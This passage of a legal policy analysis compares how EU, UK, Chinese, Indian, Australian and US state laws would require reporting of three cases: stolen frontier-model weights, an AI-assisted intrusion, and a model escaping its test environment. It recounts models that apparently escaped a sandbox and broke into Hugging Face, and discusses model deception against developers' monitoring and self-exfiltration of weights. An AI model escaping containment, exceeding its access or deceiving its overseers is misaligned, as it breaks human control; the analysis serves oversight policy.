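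The developer would report to the member state where it has its main EU establishment or its representative. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland. Irish authorities could warn the rest of the EU but might be able to do little about a theft from a server in Texas.

In case B, NIS2 covers hospitals and makers of medicines and medical devices, and a software supplier might qualify as a cloud or managed service provider. As under CISA's draft, the use of AI does not change the victim's duty to report, and the model's developer has no incident of its own to report.

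In case C, the company that owns the servers may have to report even though the damage was small. If it is one of the listed providers, it must report access that looks malicious and could have caused severe disruption. The intruder's access would probably look malicious until the developer explained it. NIS2 therefore covers some events that CISA would treat as near misses, though it leaves the reporting of other near misses voluntary. The regulation also counts small incidents together if they share a root cause, occur at least twice within six months and have a combined cost above the financial threshold. A developer whose agents kept escaping in the same way might therefore have to report, provided that each escape compromised the developer's own systems.

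### The Cyber Resilience Act covers products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements. Manufacturers, including software companies, must report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into its updates.

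A manufacturer has 24 hours to send a warning about either event and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. Both reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A phone app or a coding agent that customers install is clearly a product under the Act. The product includes any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the app needs to function, so the servers running a model behind the app can fall within the Act. A service that customers use only through a website generally falls outside it. The position of downloadable weights is less clear, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that do nothing until software runs them. A company that sold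 the weights together with that software would struggle to argue that the package was not a product.

None of this helps much in case A, because the stolen model is not on the market and copying it does not make users of the developer's other products less safe. The developer would have to report the break-in if it also put a product at risk, for instance because the intruder could reach the system that sends out updates.

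In case B, if the criminal entered the supplier's network through a flaw in a commercial software product, the product's maker would have to report the flaw once it learned of the attack. The AI developer might also have to report if the criminal used a carefully worded prompt to get past the model's safeguards. A regulator would have to stretch the Act's text to treat that as a vulnerability in the developer's product, because the drafters had conventional security flaws in mind.

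In Case C, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in a utility for installing software, according to HSF Kramer. The Act's duty to report such flaws had not yet begun. If the same thing happened today, the utility's maker would have to decide whether a model trying only to pass a test was a "malicious actor". The Act's preamble excludes flaws that people find through good-faith testing, but the models were not testing the utility for anyone.

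### Personal data, and the plan for a single entry point

Breach reporting under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depends on what data was lost or exposed, regardless of who was responsible. HSF Kramer points out that the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach expressly includes accidents, so a breach needs no human attacker. Under Article 33, the organisation that controls the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The victims in cases B and C must therefore report if the intruder reached personal data, unless that exception applies.

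Case A is less clear than under American state breach laws. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its status depends partly on how likely it is that somebody could extract the data. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that large language models do not store personal data at all. Even on the Board's view, a developer could say that the theft was unlikely to harm anyone's privacy, since a thief could get personal data such as telephone numbers much more easily elsewhere.

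A single event can require separate reports under NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies file through a single entry point run by ENISA, which would pass each report to the right authorities. The same proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people. This proposal is separate from the AI proposal in the same package, on which negotiators reached political agreement in May 2026. The entry point is not yet operating and would open about 18 months after the law took effect. It would save companies some paperwork, but a developer that does not have to report under NIS2 today still would not have to.

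### Britain's Bill, and its late turn towards AI

Britain still applies regulations from 2018, based on the EU directive that NIS2 replaced. They cover essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital providers, according to a minister's speech to Parliament recorded by Westminster Brief. Whether an incident must be reported depends on its effect on the service, so a theft that doesn't interrupt the service would normally not have to be reported.

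In November 2025 the government introduced a Bill to amend these regulations, and the Commons passed it in June 2026, as the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the Bill passes, many of its main reforms will need secondary legislation to take effect, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes.

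The Bill would add data centres, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and "critical suppliers" that regulators designate. It could cover a frontier developer that is a cloud provider, has hospitals or utilities depending on its models, or runs a large data centre in Britain. As introduced, the Bill covered data centres that serve only their owner's business if their capacity is at least 10 megawatts, which a cluster for training frontier models would easily exceed.

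Covered organisations would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive them, so the information would reach people who work on espionage as well as those who work on compliance. Business Quarter reports that the duty would also cover significant incidents that affect a system's security without immediately disrupting service. This would remove the main obstacle to reporting the theft in case A.

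The outcome in case A may depend on which data count. As introduced, the Bill required companies to consider whether an incident had compromised data relating to the users of their service. Model weights would not fit that description. In August 2026 the government proposed to broaden the types of data compromise that companies must consider, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) described the result in September as a broader test for reporting. If the new wording includes a company's own confidential data, a covered developer would probably have to report the theft.

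The Bill also covers near misses. Its definition of an incident includes events "capable of having" an adverse effect, and its definition for data centres includes events that could have had a significant impact. Some peers thought this too broad, and amendments published by the UK Parliament would have limited both definitions to actual or likely effects. Under the broader wording, a data centre operator in case C might have to report the model's entry even though it did little damage.

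In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, proposed that incident reports under the Bill state whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, including one that someone had stopped before it did harm (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). This would have improved reports from organisations the Bill already covered, but would not have extended it to any others. In October the government said it would consider how the Bill's regime could deal with serious AI incidents, near misses and the risk of losing control of autonomous systems (the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

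A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The same set of changes would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That limit might reassure a developer reporting how someone reached its model weights, because the report could help another thief.

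People disagree about how far the new powers would reach. The Cabinet Office presented its plans as protection for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause tabled that month would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. Smith may be right, but developers would not have to report incidents until ministers used the power to make rules. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a Lords committee thought the Bill too narrow and wanted cyber regulation to cover more of the economy.

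Countries other than the two that build most frontier models often use cyber laws to collect reports about AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reporting duties tend to use channels set up under older regulatory regimes. The duties therefore fall on the organisations those regimes already supervised, such as platforms and companies that deploy AI, and seldom on the model's developer.

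### China sets a deadline of hours and a threshold of money

China's reporting rules cover its frontier developers regardless of sector. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in mainland China or provides services over one. They would therefore bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, but not an American developer with no operations there.

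The measures sort incidents into four levels of severity and require reports on the top three. An ordinary company must report to its provincial internet regulator within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure must report to the authorities responsible for that infrastructure within one hour. Both must file a fuller report within 30 days of resolving the incident.

Under the Chinese measures, an incident reaches the lowest reportable level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of a million people or causes direct economic losses of 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The theft in case A exposes no personal information, and its direct cost is debatable because the developer still has its model. The EU regulation defines which expenses count towards its financial threshold, but the Chinese measures are less specific. The developer's losses might stay below 5 million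 yuan if it counted only the cost of its investigation, but would far exceed that if it counted its lost advantage over competitors.

Chinese law also makes the theft of "important data" reportable if it seriously threatens national security or social stability. The term covers data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, plausibly including the weights of a leading model. But officials identify important data partly through catalogues, and a developer whose weights appeared in none could argue that it had no reason to treat them as important data. A cautious company would probably report anyway, because four hours is very little time to settle the question.

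For cases B and C, the measures define an incident to include software faults and human error as well as attacks, so they can apply even if nobody instructed the model. The company that owns the servers in case C would still not have to report, because the damage is too small. In case B, whether the supplier must report depends on its losses and on the records the criminal obtained. The measures do not require the model's developer to report harm on another company's network.

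### India lists attacks on AI systems by name

India's rules are older and much broader. In April 2022 CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyber incidents, issued directions requiring service providers, data centres, government bodies and companies of every kind to report a listed incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it.

One of the list's twenty entries covers attacks and malicious or suspicious activities affecting systems, servers, software and applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. Others cover unauthorised access to IT systems or data, data breaches and data leaks. The theft in case A fits several of these descriptions, and the list sets no minimum loss and does not require any disruption.

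CERT-In narrowed the duty in guidance the following month. According to its FAQ, the six-hour deadline is for more serious events, such as severe attacks on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, and incidents that affect human safety. The theft of a complete frontier model should still count as a data leak. The guidance matters more for minor events in AI systems, which the list appears to cover but CERT-In may not expect reports of within six hours.

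India also comes closest to requiring a report from the developer in case B. The Indian directions apply to incidents that a company notices, while CISA's draft applies to those it experienced itself. CERT-In's guidance adds that when an incident affects several parties, any entity that notices it should report. That wording could cover a developer that saw in its logs that a criminal was using its model to break into an Indian supplier, although CERT-In may have meant the guidance for companies directly affected by the incident.

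Case C is similar. The owner of the servers has suffered unauthorised access, and the developer has noticed suspicious activity involving its own AI system. If CERT-In applied the list literally, both companies would have to report, but its guidance on seriousness might excuse them because the damage is small.

The directions also require organisations to keep system logs for 180 days and to give them to CERT-In with an incident report or on request. Those logs would be valuable to investigators in cases B and C. But it is doubtful how far India could enforce the directions against a foreign company. CERT-In says they apply to foreign companies serving Indian users. A developer with an office in Bengaluru has an obvious reason to comply, but one whose weights, staff and servers are all in California might reasonably doubt that India expected it to report a theft of the weights.

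### Australia covers the asset, not the company

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 can require an organisation to report data theft that disrupts nothing, but only if the data was stored in a critical infrastructure asset. The organisation responsible for the asset has 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly affects the asset's availability. It has 72 hours if the incident has another "relevant impact", which includes an effect on the confidentiality of information stored in the asset.

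In Australia, data storage and processing services can be critical assets, mainly when they serve government or handle important data for other critical infrastructure. A developer that ran models for a government department might qualify, but only for the systems that provided that service. In case A, the unreleased model would probably be on a research cluster elsewhere, so the developer would owe no report. CISA's draft would cover every system of a company that qualified, including those that hold internal models.

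The developer would have a separate duty to report if it paid the thief not to publish the weights. Since May 2025, a business operating in Australia with an annual turnover above A$3 million has had to report a ransom or extortion payment within 72 hours. The duty applies only if there is a link to the Australian business, and it does not arise if the thief never asks for money.

A hospital with an intensive care unit is usually a critical asset, so in case B it might have to report if the attack on its supplier affected its own systems. The supplier itself is probably outside the Act. Case C is more complicated because the definition of unauthorised access refers to access by "a person" who is not entitled to cause it. An AI model is not a legal person, but the developer that ran it is, and the developer arguably caused the access. If the servers were a critical asset, their owner would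 probably do better to report than to rely on the argument that no person caused the access.

### Which texts come closest to covering case A

The EU's Regulation 2024/2690 describes the loss in case A most precisely. It clearly requires a developer that falls within its list of covered entities to report the theft of a trade secret, whether or not anyone has used the secret. But a developer can dispute that it is a cloud provider. The Commission could remove most of this doubt by saying how the existing definition of that term applies to companies that sell access to models.

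India's directions avoid that problem because they bind almost every company and explicitly mention AI systems, but their coverage depends heavily on which incidents CERT-In considers serious and which foreign companies it thinks it can reach. If the Indian and EU rules both applied to a developer that confirmed a theft of model weights at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it would owe India a report by 3 p.m. that day and the EU a warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, while CISA's draft rule would give it until Thursday.

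| Law | Case A: stolen weights | Case B: AI-enabled intrusion | Case C: model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Probably yes, if the developer counts as a cloud provider. Its cloud host: arguable | Supplier: yes, if covered and the incident is significant. Developer: no | Server owner: yes, if listed and the access looked malicious and could have caused severe disruption. Developer: usually no |
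| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | No, unless the break-in also endangers a product | Maker of any exploited product: yes. Developer: doubtful | Maker of any exploited product: unclear, as the model may not be a "malicious actor" |
| EU: GDPR | Doubtful, as it depends on whether the weights contain personal data and whether people are at risk | Supplier: only if personal data is at risk. Developer: no | Server owner: only if personal data is at risk. Developer: no |
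| UK: Bill (not yet law) | Possibly, if the developer is covered and the wider data test includes its weights | Supplier: if covered and the impact is significant. Developer: no | Server owner: possibly, if covered. Developer: not without new AI rules |
| China: 2025 measures | Probably yes for a Chinese developer, through financial loss or "important data" | Supplier: yes, above the severity threshold. Developer: no | Probably not, as the damage is small |
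| India: 2022 directions | Yes, if the developer is within India's reach | Supplier: yes, if serious. Developer: arguably, once it notices | Both companies: arguably, but the incident may not be serious enough |
| Australia: 2018 Act | Only if the weights were in a critical asset | Hospital: if its own asset is affected. Supplier and developer: probably not | Server owner: only if the servers are a critical asset and the impact is relevant. Developer: no |

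## What the AI-specific laws say

In cases B and C, most cyber laws require nothing from the model's developer, because the break-in happened to another company. Laws written for AI avoid that problem because they apply to the company that trained the model. They also mention model weights, which no cyber law in force does. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable incident but take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required reports about the most capable models since August 2025.

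### What SB 53 makes a developer report

SB 53 applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but the duty to report incidents applies regardless of revenue. A young laboratory that CIRCIA would treat as a small business would therefore have to report. The duty starts with training, so it covers unreleased models as fully as public ones.

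Few companies meet the computing threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models have exceeded it so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are available to the state's residents, which would include every major developer in the world.

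These companies must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
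- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

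A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Case A: the theft counts only if somebody is hurt

SB 53 does not require a report in case A, because the theft has injured nobody. This is true regardless of how valuable the model is, who stole it or how complete the copy is.

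The 24-hour deadline does not help either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights does not become one until it results in an injury. If a developer learned that the thief planned to use the model in an attack the following week, this law would not require the developer to warn anyone.

The category for catastrophic harm doesn't cover a human outsider copying the weights, because it requires the model itself to be doing something dangerous. A developer's lawyers would still have to consider that category, because the law counts intangible property and the weights of a leading model could easily be worth more than $1 billion.

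Under SB 53, the answer might differ if the model copied its own weights to an outside server. The model would then be evading its developer's control, and the developer could have lost a trade secret worth more than $1 billion. The developer could argue that it still has the weights and has lost only their secrecy. A fall in its share price would not count as property damage, because the law excludes lost equity value. Under CISA's draft, it makes no difference whether a person or the model took the weights.

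The theft could also become reportable later. Suppose a developer discovers the theft in January, and in April somebody uses an unidentified AI model to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. The developer has a critical safety incident to report only if the attacker used the stolen copy, and it may never find out. Even if it did, the report would come too late to help anyone look for the copy before it was first used to cause harm.

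SB 53 could indirectly require a developer to report the theft of model weights. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights would risk a penalty if it broke the promise, but the law does not require developers to make that promise.

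### How the injury requirement got in

Earlier bills would have required developers to report some incidents even if no one was injured. Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, these included the theft of a model's weights, unauthorised access to them and their escape, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, a deadline that Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among SB 1047's most controversial provisions.

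The first text of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used very similar wording. It required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. A developer in case A could have argued that the theft did not increase that risk, but this would have been hard to defend if the model was dangerous enough to need safeguards, because a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards.

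SB 53 began with a wider definition than either. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a foundation model's weights, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The incident did not have to cause an injury, increase risk or involve a minimum loss. The developer in case A would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General.

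By September, legislators had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also excluded models below the computing threshold, dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups wanted amendments. The analysis does not identify who objected to the definition of weight theft.

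There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July text, because "unauthorised access" with no threshold could include an engineer opening a file without the right permission, and companies would have had to report many such events. But injury is a poor test for separating a trivial lapse from the loss of a whole model. According to SB 53's findings, reports should keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The theft of a frontier model creates an emerging risk, but the final wording excludes the theft until it has caused an injury.

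| Text | When a theft of weights is reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | If it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, first text (June 2025) | If it gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Always | 15 days |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | If death or bodily injury results | 15 days |
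| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | If death or bodily injury results | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (July 2026) | If death or bodily injury results | 72 hours |

### Cases B and C under the state definition

The developer in case B does not have to report under SB 53. Nobody has taken its weights, and it has not lost control of its model, which did what a user asked. The break-in falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

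Even a much worse attack might not qualify, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A criminal who chooses the target and directs the work arguably provides all three. If such an attack shut down dozens of hospitals, the developer could argue that the harm did not come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The July draft would have avoided this problem because its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text dropped the words about assistance.

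Case C is harder because the model has left its test environment, which looks like a loss of control, but that category requires death or bodily injury. Only the deception category can apply without any harm, and it has several conditions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies those conditions to the Hugging Face breach and finds it far from clear that the breach met them all.

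The model must first have deceived its developer. A model that finds an open network connection and uses it has broken a restriction but may not have hidden anything. Deleting its logs or giving a false account of its work would be much stronger evidence of deception, but the facts of case C include neither.

The developer might also claim that the behaviour is excluded because it happened during an evaluation. The exclusion applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. A test of hacking skill inside a closed environment is not designed to do that, so the exclusion should not apply to most escapes.

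The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. A model that can and will break into a real company arguably demonstrates such a risk, but a developer could answer that the model took a shortcut in a test and caused little damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot settle such questions without the information a report is supposed to provide. Currently, the developer makes this judgement itself, before the state knows that anything happened.

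California does receive some information about unreleased models by another route. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The developer might include an escape like the one in case C if it thought the escape relevant. However, the summary describes risks in general and has no deadline tied to an incident.

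### New York and Illinois copied the events and shortened the deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The compromise became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026). It repealed the original text, including the provision on stolen weights, and adopted California's four categories word for word.

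New York lawmakers kept their 72-hour reporting deadline, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They also kept the rule that the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This can be earlier than in California, where the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident.

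The difference between the two laws matters most for stolen weights. In the hospital attack example, the developer may never be able to prove that the attacker used its model. It might, however, recognise patterns typical of the model in the attacker's code, or find that the attack used a capability no other model had. In California the developer could still say that it had not discovered a critical safety incident, but in New York those facts could be enough to start the reporting period.

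The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. An unreleased model has not been deployed, so the law would not cover it if the developer trained and ran it entirely outside New York. This limit would not exclude a model that the developer's researchers in Manhattan had worked on.

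Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its definition of a critical safety incident again matches California's, and its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as in New York. Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor would check compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. It might therefore find that a developer had failed to protect its weights, but that finding would not make a theft reportable.

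Reports go to the emergency services office in California, to a new office within the financial regulator in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. In all three states, officials may pass reports to the federal government, and reports are exempt from public records requests. Reports can be very short. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it, from which an official could not establish how a thief got in.

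All frontier developers must report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Could a federal cyber report replace the state one?

SB 53 allows California to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It does not have to require reports to California.

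A developer that wants to use the federal rule must tell the office. From then on, the developer satisfies California's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer satisfies the conditions.

CIRCIA would be stricter than California's law in that its deadline would be 72 hours rather than 15 days, and CISA's draft would probably cover a theft of weights that injured nobody. But CIRCIA would not cover other events on California's list. If a model helped somebody make a chemical weapon, or deceived its developer without harming any computer system, there might be no substantial cyber incident to report. CIRCIA also has no 24-hour deadline for threats to life.

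The condition about purpose is also an obstacle, because Congress wrote CIRCIA to protect critical infrastructure from cyber incidents, not to detect catastrophic risks from frontier models. California could argue that cyberattacks by autonomous models are one of those risks. That would support designating CIRCIA for some incidents, but California's law requires equivalence to its reporting section as a whole. Under the draft's wording, CIRCIA probably does not qualify.

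Developers would have little reason to want CIRCIA reporting to replace California's reporting requirement. A company covered by CIRCIA must file its federal reports anyway, and critical safety incidents are so rare under the state definition that avoiding the state report would save almost no work. A company that chose to substitute CIRCIA reporting would also make any failure to report under CIRCIA a breach of California law.

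Federal guidance written for AI would be a better candidate. SB 53 expressly allows guidance documents, so the October 2026 practices on control incidents could in principle qualify, as could the disclosure procedure that the White House task force ordered. Either would need reporting standards at least as strict as California's. If California designated the October practices and a developer chose to follow them, the state could enforce them against that developer even though they are voluntary under federal law.

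New York's clause is almost the same, except that a developer must send the state a copy of any federal report at the same time. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. CIRCIA does not require such audits, so it could not qualify there. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a future federal framework with audits, incident reporting and risk assessments might qualify.

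### The EU AI Act and its two reporting duties

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
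- serious harm to property or the environment.

As Sidhu and colleagues point out, this definition requires harm to have occurred, so it excludes near misses. Its thresholds are still much lower than the state laws' thresholds for catastrophic harm, since one serious injury is enough to meet them. The words "directly or indirectly" also allow for a chain of events between the model and the harm.

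Two separate duties use this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other incidents. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. It requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers Article 73 and expressly excludes Article 55.

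The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments whose AI part negotiators agreed in May 2026, made the distinction more important. It postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, so Article 73 has little to apply to until then. It does not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Those have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

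It also did not postpone the Commission's power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above any penalty in the state laws.

Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

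### The code of practice names stolen weights

Article 55 does not set a deadline in days. That detail comes from a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company that has signed the code must send its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
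- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks";
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

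The code defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". This definition covers case A and does not mention injury. On the code's wording alone, a signatory would have to report the theft within five days.

The code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches may not settle whether developers must report every theft of weights, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches. The code's other three deadlines match harms in that definition. The code also gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own. A developer could therefore argue that it must report a theft of weights within five days only if the theft also led to one of the harms in the Act.

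Of these harms, serious harm to property is the most likely to apply to case A, but it is unclear whether the loss of the weights' secrecy counts. The duty to report is therefore doubtful without the code.

The argument for reporting is stronger under the code. Signatories agreed to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of managing systemic risk, and a thief who can run a dangerous model without safeguards adds to that risk. A signatory that did not report a theft would have to explain to the AI Office why it had ignored an event named in the code. But it could argue that the narrower reading does not make the five-day deadline redundant, because the deadline would still apply to thefts that led to other harm. Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

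The Commission's reporting template, published on 4 November 2025, does not resolve this, because a form cannot widen the legal definition of what companies must report. Its fields follow the information that the code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal expected the form to have a clear field for whether a report was initial, intermediate or final.

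Officials would still learn far more from a completed form than from a report in California. The developer must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and its own response, and it can recommend action to the authorities. It must eventually add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a developer might still hesitate to file one. Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, and an account of how a thief copied the weights could suggest that the developer had not met that requirement.

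The code goes furthest beyond other laws in case B. The criminal used the developer's model in a cyberattack, so if the breach was serious, a signatory would have to report it within five days of learning of its model's involvement, even if the signatory itself was not breached. Without the code, the developer would have to report only if the break-in led to one of the harms in the Act's definition. The exposure of patients' records could qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

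These commitments apply only to companies that have signed the code. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI is a full signatory, and that the agents' posts on a dormant German wiki did not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Meta refused to sign when the code came out in 2025. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can argue for its own reading of what counts as a serious incident and how quickly it must report one.

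### Models that have never been on the market

The AI Act may not apply at all to the models in cases A and C, because nobody has released them. The Act is largely a product law. It defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the EU market. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) paraphrases this as an organisation that develops models and distributes them under its own brand. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development activity before that point.

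Read literally, Article 55 therefore does not cover a model that has never left the company's own computers, even if the company sells other models in Europe. The developer could argue that it is a provider only of its public models and merely owns the unreleased one.

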